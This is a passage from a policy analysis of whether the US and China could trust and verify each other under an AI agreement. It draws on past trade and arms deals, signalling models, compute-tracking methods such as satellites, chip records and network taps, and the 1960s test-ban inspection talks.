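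The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, after a break of about 20 months. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that officers have met twice a year since then, most recently in Shanghai during the November 2026 summit. They reviewed how both navies were applying a code for unplanned encounters at sea. The 1998 agreement has survived, but Beijing was willing to interrupt it over a dispute unrelated to ship safety.

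Washington has also withheld diplomatic contact to show disapproval, as when it called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing because of the Chinese surveillance balloon. A crisis over Taiwan could disrupt an AI dialogue in the same way, even if both governments had kept all their promises about AI.

### Phase One and the soybean pledge

China's clearest failure to keep a promise came under the Phase One trade deal of January 2020. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. It met about 57 percent of its total commitment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) puts the commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217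 billion. By those figures, China's purchases fell below the 2017 rate.

Beijing denies that it failed to comply. *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal* (Wang, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry told Washington not to "shift blame". The pandemic explains part of the gap, since it began to disrupt trade within weeks of the signing. But the Congressional Research Service also blames China's own efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy.

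Both governments could track the shortfall in trade data, so monitoring was not the problem. The deal allowed either side to take proportionate action if a dispute lasted more than 90 days, yet the United States opened its formal investigation only in October 2025, almost four years after the purchasing period ended. Most earlier US tariffs had stayed in place, so China already faced much of the penalty for breaking the deal and could not expect full relief if it complied.

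China did better on a smaller promise. After the Busan meeting in 2025, the White House said that China would buy 12 million tons of American soybeans by the end of the year, a deadline that later moved to February. Traders told Gu and Cang (*China's soy purchases hit 12 million tons to meet US pledge*) that China reached the target in January, and Bessent said that He Lifeng had confirmed it. Much of the crop went through Sinograin, the state company that manages China's reserves, so Beijing could order the purchases itself. A further pledge of 25 million tons a year until 2028 will be harder to keep, because China has been trying to depend less on American farmers.

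### American promises, seen from Beijing

Chinese officials who doubt Washington's word have a strong example in the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was a party. In 2015 the United States agreed to lift sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. The deal was easier for him to abandon because Obama had never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty.

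The US withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Moscow in August 2019 is a weaker example of bad faith. The United States had accused Russia for years of deploying a banned missile, and it gave the six months' notice that the treaty required. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles that the treaty banned. The Senate had approved the treaty, but the president left it without another vote. Senate approval of an AI treaty would therefore give Beijing only limited protection against a change of president.

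Export controls are a different kind of grievance because they mostly broke no promise, since Washington had not agreed to leave its rules alone. The Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Trump blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, later approved sales of the stronger H200, and then moved against rented chips this November. These changes make it hard for Beijing to estimate what an American concession will be worth in a year.

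Tariffs have been just as changeable. The American notice on Phase One shows that the rate on one list of Chinese goods went from a planned 10 percent to 15 and then to 7.5 in about six months in 2019 and 2020. The Trade Representative justified some increases by citing China's retreat from commitments made in the negotiations, so each government can blame the other for part of the instability.

Xi has led China since 2012 and faces no election, so American negotiators have less reason to worry that a successor will suddenly reverse course. But no independent court or legislature can stop Xi from changing his mind.

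### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often a stronger one. American agencies accused several Chinese labs of it in September, and critics of talks cite it as further proof that China does not keep its commitments. Distillation does cause distrust, but no existing promise clearly covers it.

The 2015 pledge applies to theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports. The accused labs are companies that sent requests to American models, so Washington would have to show that the Chinese state was involved. Phase One protects trade secrets and can shift the burden of proof to the accused, for example if a secret's owner shows that the accused had access to it and used materially the same information. But that rule was written for confidential documents, and an American lab that sells its model's answers to the public would struggle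 to call them secret, even if collecting them in bulk broke its terms of service.

Efforts to detect distillation also contribute to a Chinese complaint. A company has to study who is using its models and how, and in its August post Yuyuantantian accused Anthropic of covertly monitoring users. Most of the evidence of distillation is in American companies' own logs, which Beijing has little reason to accept at face value.

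A narrow promise might help. Beijing could agree to act against labs that use false accounts to collect American models' outputs, and American companies could give both governments evidence of specific cases. Chinese labs would lose something by complying, so Washington would learn more from enforcement than from another general pledge to respect intellectual property.

### Which kinds of promise held

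| Promise | Result | What breaking it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| China: end commercial hacking (2015) | Detected break-ins fell, but hacking later resumed | A lot while sanctions loomed, less once tariffs were in force |
| China: hold maritime safety talks (1998) | Suspended for 20 months, then resumed | Little |
| China: increase purchases under Phase One | Missed by a wide margin | Little, since most tariffs stayed anyway |
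| China: buy 12 million tons of soybeans | Met after the deadline moved | Possibly the trade truce |
| United States: lift sanctions on Iran | Broken by the next president | Little at home for a president who had campaigned against the deal |

China kept its word best when the task was small, the deadline was close and the United States still had something to withhold. Being able to see whether China complied was not enough on its own, as the Phase One trade deal shows. There are few cases, and each has several possible explanations, so this pattern still needs testing. It suggests that an AI agreement should release benefits in stages and avoid targets that a government cannot meet by issuing orders. It also counts against the general claim that China does not keep its word, because that claim would not explain why China met one purchasing target and missed another.

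None of these promises required either government to hold back a technology it considered decisive. The temptation to cheat on a limit to frontier AI would be much stronger than the temptation to break any of these earlier promises.

### Costly signals and small first steps

Governments that start with little trust can sometimes build it. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains how they can do so through costly signals, which are actions that a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to take just to look trustworthy. Its main example is the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In Kydd's model, each side is either benign and would rather return cooperation than exploit it, or hostile and would rather exploit it. Neither side knows the other's type, but they deal with each other twice and can learn something from the first round before the second.

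Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into a game played for money. In the second round, a benign player earns $1 if both players cooperate and 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperates. A hostile player earns 67 cents if both cooperate and $1 for exploiting a partner. Any player who is exploited gets nothing, and each player gets 33 cents if neither cooperates. A benign player should therefore cooperate in that round only if they think their partner is more likely than not to be benign.

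Suppose each player initially sees only a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. If the first round is worth a fifth as much as the second, a hostile player does better to cooperate at first and wait for the larger gain in the second round. If the first round is worth more than twice as much as the second, a benign player will not risk cooperating in it. If it is worth between about two-thirds and twice as much, benign players cooperate and hostile ones do not, so the first move shows which type each player is.

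Lower trust calls for a smaller first step and leaves less room for error. If the chance is one in ten, the same payoffs imply a first step worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second. Kydd concludes that a suitable step exists at any level of mistrust, but real negotiators don't know the payoffs or the probabilities and could easily miss such a narrow range.

The experiment, whose 321 participants were mostly students, supports the mechanism but only some of the optimism. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was benign. But when initial trust was low, pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at the middling stakes that should have worked best. Officials may behave differently, since they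 have more experience than students but also more to lose.

Signals may also fail to persuade the people who most need convincing. *Price of Peace* (2020) used survey experiments on the Iran deal and found that costly signals changed the views of Americans who needed reassurance least. A Chinese concession on AI could likewise encourage supporters of talks in Washington without persuading the hawks.

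By Kydd's logic, a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is weak evidence of either government's intentions, because a hostile government could make it while giving up almost nothing. Either government would give stronger evidence by using the new incident channel to report an embarrassing accident. China could also do so by holding back a powerful open-weight model for safety reasons, and the United States could by committing to introduce no new chip rules for a fixed period. Each step would mean giving something up, but neither country would lose its position in AI if the other failed to respond.

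### Can a powerful state commit itself to restraint?

Small steps work less well if one country expects to become overwhelmingly strong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are unsure whether AI can give any country such dominance, but they worry that a rival might attack first if it believes AI can.

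They identify two obstacles. The first is that power shifts. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. In the worked example, if America gained 40 from exploiting a decisive lead and lost 10 from the damage to its reputation, China should not believe a promise of restraint. The second is that intentions change, because new people take office and power may change those already there. Even if Trump sent a costly signal, Beijing would learn little from it about the intentions of whoever is president in 2029.

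Spending money now to look peaceful does not solve either problem. An aggressive government would spend the money too, since it has even more to gain from not being attacked before it is ready. A public promise works slightly better because breaking it has consequences, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a rival, and a dominant country might not care what others think.

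Patell and Guest find more promise in costs that a government recovers by keeping its word. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. In the example above, the chips would have to be worth more than 30 for restraint to be the better choice. This resembles the idea of renting chips to China in return for safety commitments, except that the stronger country puts its own compute at risk. Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington is very unlikely to accept this today, and that a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back by force.

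More ordinary measures would give weaker reassurance. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, and the Pentagon could allow more oversight of secret weapons programs that use AI. Regular diplomacy would help Beijing notice if American intentions changed. These measures may be enough if China is unsure that dominance is possible or expects to catch up eventually, because it would then need reassurance only for a limited time.

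The strongest commitment would be to make the threatening action impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it, but developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. China would also have to be confident that nobody had altered the systems it knew about, and that the United States was not training others in a hidden data centre.

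## Whether each side could check that the other complies

An agreement needs less trust when each side can verify that the other is complying. Critics doubt that verification can work for AI. R Street, for example, objected that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage.

The nearest equivalent is compute, the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that large runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, and that states can restrict who buys the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other things a government might want to confirm, such as safety tests, evaluation results and how people use a model after release. Unlike compute, these have no physical footprint.

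In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) base a draft treaty on this measure. MIRI is a Californian organization that wants a halt to frontier development. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval for runs above 10^22, and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside monitored sites. The H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban but does little to enforce the approval rule.

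Compute is still a worse measure than battleship tonnage. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that interwar limits on battleships worked better than other arms limits of the period because spies could check them without inspections. Nobody can count a chip's operations from outside the building. The same amount of compute also produces a more capable model each year, whereas a ton of battleship meant roughly the same thing from one year to the next.

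### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can observe a country without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Sites of that size need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building. In the test behind this estimate, an image classifier missed four data centres in its sample, all below 10 megawatts. The test is thin evidence for a precise limit. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site with a tenth as many chips has cooling equipment much like a hospital's.

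Electricity records have a similar weakness, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw power steadily day and night, as AI chips do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Ansari found no published figures on how often power data would raise a false alarm. American officials would also have to rely on records from Chinese utilities, and the Chinese state owns the largest of them.

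Neither method shows what the computers inside a building are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images as a supplement to six stronger layers of checking. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper concludes that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so if one failed, others could still work. The analysis covers activities that use thousands of chips for months, and the paper warns that much of the technology does not exist yet.

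### Chip supply records

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking chips instead of looking for data centres, because the important data centres may become hard to find. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that authorities could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. They do not think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

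Chips made in China complicate verification. Washington can ask Nvidia and TSMC for sales records, but it would need Beijing's cooperation to see what SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, produces. Beijing would want the same access to factories that serve the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would confirm each other's domestic enforcement, which may be harder than tracking the chips.

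Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unexplained, or 5 percent of the total. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of them to particular sites, though it looked only for large sites.

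Export controls have already exposed weak points in these records, and a smuggled chip may leave no formal record. US rules require exporters to trace buyers down the supply chain. But the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, finds gaps in enforcement and recommends stricter checks on intermediaries.

### Inspectors and devices at declared sites

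Once a government has declared its data centres, the other side can check them directly. Scher and colleagues propose initially giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Remote video inspection is a less intrusive way to confirm that the chips are where their owner says they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as relatively established. In some of these inspections, an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go.

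A camera can show that 20,000 chips are in a hall, but not whether they are being used to serve customers or train a new model. Software can be used to distinguish the two fairly accurately when the owner cooperates. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as power draw and network traffic. But even at that accuracy, many alarms would be false. If one workload in a hundred were undeclared training and the classifier mislabeled 5 percent of both training and other workloads, about five in six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an owner who tries to disguise the workload.

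The technical layers that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to work even against such an owner. Features inside the chips could log what each chip does, which would give the most detailed picture. But China would have to trust logs from chips designed in America, and the United States would have to trust logs from chips designed by Huawei. Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the site has declared. They require less trust because both governments could examine the devices before installing them.

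Inspectors could use power meters and similar sensors to compare a site's electricity use with its declared work. If the declared work explains only 70 percent of the operations implied by the electricity use, the owner has to account for the rest. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared training run to see if they get the same result. Both methods still pose technical problems. If these methods proved too unreliable, the owner could disconnect the chips and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. That would be convincing, but the owner would lose every legitimate use of the chips.

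### Whistleblowers, interviews and research

Checks that rely on people need no new hardware and also cover hidden sites, where no inspector has installed a meter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce limits on AI research and ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects. The proposal is modeled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money alone would not be enough for an engineer in a secret Chinese laboratory, so Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

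Whether insiders will reveal a violation depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are, and both are hard to estimate from outside. A one-party state can choose its staff carefully and punish anyone who talks, but secret American programs also stay hidden for years. Interviews have similar limits, although investigators may learn where to look from inconsistent answers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have the right to interview staff, and members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. No member has ever demanded one, so such a right may be too provocative to use.

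Research is hard to check because much of it needs little compute. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are more visible. Checking is also easier if, as may be the case, only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. That will help less as AI systems do more of the research, because interviewing former colleagues and offering families asylum are only possible with human researchers.

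### Deployed models and military software

Either government can easily examine a model that a company offers to the public by sending it questions, and can study an open-weight model in as much detail as it likes. Versions that a lab or an army uses internally are harder to examine. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The two governments could therefore monitor the training of a dangerous model much more easily than its use. A government also could not prove that it had deleted a model, because it might have kept a copy.

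Military software is the hardest to observe. Two identical drones may follow different rules about when a human must approve an attack, and an update can change those rules without any change visible to a satellite. Public documents provide some clues. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on the Chinese military's published requests to suppliers, which are often explicit about the surveillance, cyber and space systems it wants. These requests show what the military hopes to buy but not how it uses what it gets, so the critics' comparison with tonnage is largely right for military software.

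### How much of this exists

| Check | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Small sites |
| Chip supply records | In use for export controls | Intermediaries, smuggling and chips made in China |
| Video inspections | Relatively established | Cannot show what chips are computing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start with little preparation | Unknown effectiveness |
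| Network taps | Early pilots | Volume of data and large-scale manufacturing |
| Power sensors and reruns | Under development | Matching measurements to declared work |
| Meters built into chips | No working prototypes | Trust in the chip's designer |

Estimates of how long the missing parts would take to develop differ widely. Ansari reports that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop meters inside chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began today would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By contrast, *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay about a proposal for a US-Chinese agreement, estimates that the technology for monitoring declared data centres is one or two years away.

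Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what has to be built. Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing data centres, while meters inside chips have to wait until the old chips wear out or someone replaces them. But the shorter estimate is optimistic. Its author has recommended grants to groups that are building the technology, and the practical work is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering company's own pilot, which combines network taps with reruns on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. A rack holds dozens of chips at most, while a frontier data centre holds tens of thousands or more. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, says that engineers still have to establish whether manufacturers can mass-produce taps that handle enough data.

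An agreement signed next year would therefore have to rely on satellites, supply records, inspectors and informants. These might be enough to check compliance with a rule about very large declared sites, but not with a rule about what researchers may study.

### What a hidden project could do

No combination of checks would find every chip. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof" because finding one secret data centre proves a violation, while any number of inspections that find nothing would still not prove compliance. The practical question is how much a government could do with the chips inspectors missed.

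In one version of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a negotiated slowdown, China runs a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million. Other AI Futures Project estimates are higher. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for what China could divert in the year before a deal, with a median of 1.5 million chips. That estimate doesn't account for later efforts to detect them. *Introducing Plan A* allows for 1.5 percent, which would be 3 million chips.

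Even the smallest of these projects, with half a million H100s, would have five times as many chips as the upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. At the speed assumed above, it would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under an hour and a half. It could easily train a model as strong as today's best in secret, so an agreement meant to prevent such models would have failed.

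The secret project looks much weaker compared with its legal competitors. The scenario assumes that about half of the world's 200 million chips are used for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the secret project has. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to produce runaway improvement and a decisive strategic advantage. If so, the two governments would have years to find it.

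That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Barnett cites figures suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given ability level falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a project with one two-hundredth of the compute would take just under five years to match what the whole legal effort can do now. At the fast end, it would take about 16 months. Plan A gets a longer delay by restricting research on algorithms while letting the legal stock of chips grow, since ideas can leak to a secret project but chips cannot. The agreement would then rely on research restrictions, which are among the hardest to verify.

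A project of 500,000 chips would also be hard to hide. That many H100s would draw roughly 500 megawatts, fifty times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable, although newer chips do more work for the same power. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could probably hide 10,000 chips, and that hiding 100,000 would be difficult but not impossible. For a project with 100,000 chips, the gap to the legal effort would be a thousandfold and would take a little over six years to close at the slow rate.

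A project that stole a finished model could skip most of this, because running a model takes few chips. Security at the legal laboratories therefore matters as much as the search for hidden ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post defending the scenario, describes the collapse of the deal as a bigger risk than a covert project. That seems right under the ten-year estimate but not under the 16-month one.

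### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare, even though arms races waste so much money, because a rival who can see enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to win a war. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by allowing inspections, but the rival may then use what it learns, and limiting what inspectors see too much would let the monitored state cheat.

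Their model shows when a deal can survive without inspectors. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, the monitored state complies if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a round that fails. S is the benefit of the deal, which the state loses if it is caught. G is the state's gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of each round.

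Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. The state then complies if the chance of detection is at least 39 percent. If satellites and spies can detect a violation that reliably, the two sides need no inspections. If they cannot, the state has to allow inspections, and the deal must then also be safe for it. When G is above 210, even certain detection does not deter the state, because its attempt might succeed before the rival can respond. A government that expects frontier AI to bring decisive power may see itself in that position.

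Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing left to hide, because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad arms limits without them. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

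Political scientists have extended the argument to dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. Agreements are harder when the military version looks like the civilian one, because inspectors need to get closer to tell them apart. They are also harder when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors who get close will see many things unrelated to the agreement. Long-range missiles are distinctive and have few uses, and states have limited them several times. Drones and cyber weapons resemble civilian technology and are widely used, and states have reached almost no agreements on them.

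Limits on military AI software would be hard to verify, as they are for drones and cyber weapons. Limits on frontier training would be easier to verify, at least for now, because it happens in a modest number of very large, distinctive buildings. However, these buildings also serve banks, hospitals and perhaps armies, so an inspector inside one could learn a great deal about those users.

An inspector could not take a warship home, but might be able to copy an AI model. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. American labs would worry most about theft because they have the strongest models. Beijing may worry more about revealing weakness. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, predicts that China will conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses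 in AI. An honest count of Chinese chips would show American officials how well their export controls were working. Each country would also be giving its rival a list of targets.

### Checks that reveal little else

Some technical proposals try to avoid the trade-off by letting inspectors check evidence they never see. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes one such design, in which network taps record what passes between the chips at a declared site. The owner keeps the records and gives the other side only signed hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone changed the records. Later, the other side picks some records at random. The owner feeds them into a sealed system that checks them and reports the result in a format both sides agreed on in advance. Inspectors can learn whether the work matched the declaration without seeing the model, the data or the customers.

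Inspectors need to check only a small sample of the records. If they check 1 percent at random and a forbidden training run has left 500 false records, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is more than 99 percent. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the same approach and proposes doing the checks on machines with no outside connection. The parts that guard secrets would be as simple as possible, so that each government could build and inspect its own.

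This is a good answer to the fear of theft, if it works at full scale, but a weaker answer to the other fears. The owner must still disclose the location and rough size of its data centres. The method also does not apply to undeclared chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which sets out a schematic design for the tapping device, leaves them outside its scope. Military data centres are probably the hardest case, because a government could refuse to admit inspectors for honest reasons and its rival would have no way to tell whether they were honest.

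Ansari argues that monitoring devices do not need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, an approach international nuclear inspectors also use. If one government found a broken seal on the other's device, it could treat that as a reason to respond even if it did not know what had happened behind the seal.

### The narrowing window for monitoring

Monitoring depends on two conditions that may not last: dangerous models need many chips, and few companies can make those chips. The first weakens as algorithms improve, because the same ability then takes less computation. An ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22, and so fall below the draft treaty's threshold for approval, in about four years at the slow end of Barnett's range and in under 14 months at the fast end. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to monitor ever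 smaller sites, including ones too small for satellites to find.

Better methods of training across several sites would have a similar effect, since a large run would no longer need a large building. Chips are also spreading, though most of the world's AI computing power is still in a few large data centres. As the total grows, even a small share of chips that is unaccounted for amounts to a lot of compute. If five percent were missing, that would be 1 million chips out of 20 million, but 10 million out of 200 million.

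The concentration of chipmaking looks more durable. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect it to disperse in the next few years, and Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. Ansari is less confident and warns that this concentration may keep hardware monitoring practical for only about as long as it takes to develop the meters. If algorithms improve even at the slow end of Barnett's range, meters inside chips would be ready too late to enforce a threshold set today, though taps and sensors might be ready in time.

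Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo an advance in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model, whereas a government that refuses inspections can change its mind. He also doubts that anyone would recognize the point of no return when it came. He and Scher both work at MIRI, which favors early restrictions, but the argument for preparing early does not depend on sharing that aim, because even a government that never wants to slow AI down loses little by knowing where the chips are.

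*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing such methods on exported chips first, which would help Washington enforce its export controls even if the two governments never reach a deal. Beijing would probably see this as surveillance, because it already suspects that American chips contain backdoors. China would find it easier to accept a joint trial with an equal number of chips in each country and devices that both sides had taken apart beforehand. Such a trial would also test whether either government would let the other's engineers into one of its data centres.

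## What the US-Soviet arms talks show and do not show

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspections for most of the Cold War, yet between 1963 and 1987 they signed agreements on nuclear testing, missiles and accidents. Supporters of talks with China often cite this record. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points to American and Soviet work on preventing unintended nuclear detonations as evidence that rivals can cooperate even on matters tied to strategic competition.

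The argument is that Americans and Soviets distrusted each other at least as much as Americans and Chinese do today and still reached deals that served both, so Washington and Beijing could too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks hostility alone rules out a deal. President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed on a test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Richard Nixon signed the first missile limits in Moscow weeks after mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

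The record proves less about AI, because the terms the superpowers agreed on depended on the kind of weapons they had and on how much each side could see of the other's. Their negotiations also often failed. An American plan for international control of atomic energy collapsed in the 1940s, a 1958 conference on surprise attack ended without a result, and neither side's 1962 draft for general disarmament was adopted.

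### The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963

In the 1950s, hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout far beyond the test sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from one American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to the death of at least one of them. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly to improve the American image abroad, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to continue in order to stay ahead.

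A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe argued in March 1958 that a test ban would preserve the American lead, since the United States would soon be ahead in nearly every class of weapon. That summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a monitoring network. They thought 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground tests as small as five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection. That autumn, the three nuclear powers stopped testing and began negotiating.

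A mistake soon set the talks back. In January 1959 the Americans said data from their latest underground tests showed that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The Soviets called this a diversion and challenged the figures. The figures were wrong, because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

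The negotiators had nonetheless narrowed their differences by the spring of 1960. They agreed to ban all but small underground tests and to put a moratorium on those. Their leaders were to settle the moratorium's length and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit failed.

The mutual test moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. It ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviets resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April. By moving first, the Soviets gained a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing.

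### The bargaining over inspections

Seismographs could record an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to a fixed number of suspicious sites each year, while the Soviets said each country's own instruments were enough. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's secret internal history, *Comprehensive Test Ban*, gives this dispute as the reason a full ban was impossible in 1963. The offers below come from Burr and Montford and from Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

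| Date | Yearly inspections the West asked for | Yearly inspections the Soviets offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February to April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

In January 1963 Kennedy secretly authorized his negotiator, William Foster, to go below seven and settle at five, but the Soviets would not discuss any number above three. If five was Kennedy's minimum and three was Khrushchev's maximum, there was no zone of possible agreement.

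The difference between three inspections and seven mattered. Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought that American intelligence might explain up to half of them, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the File*. If 25 remained and five of those were secret tests, three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have about a 50 percent chance of exposing at least one test. Five inspections would have a 71 percent chance, and seven would have 84 percent. If there were just one secret test, the chances would be 12, 20 and 28 percent. These figures assume that inspectors always recognized a test when they visited its site. Foster's staff thought the Soviets could probably get away with one small test, or perhaps a few, but not with a meaningful series.

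The two sides may have been further apart than their inspection numbers suggest. Khrushchev wrote in January 1963 that inspections were unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only to reach agreement, according to the notes to Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. Six months earlier, the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, had predicted that Khrushchev would accept one or two at most, and probably none. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where conservatives in both parties thought his terms were too lenient. A treaty with five inspections might have failed there even if Khrushchev had signed it.

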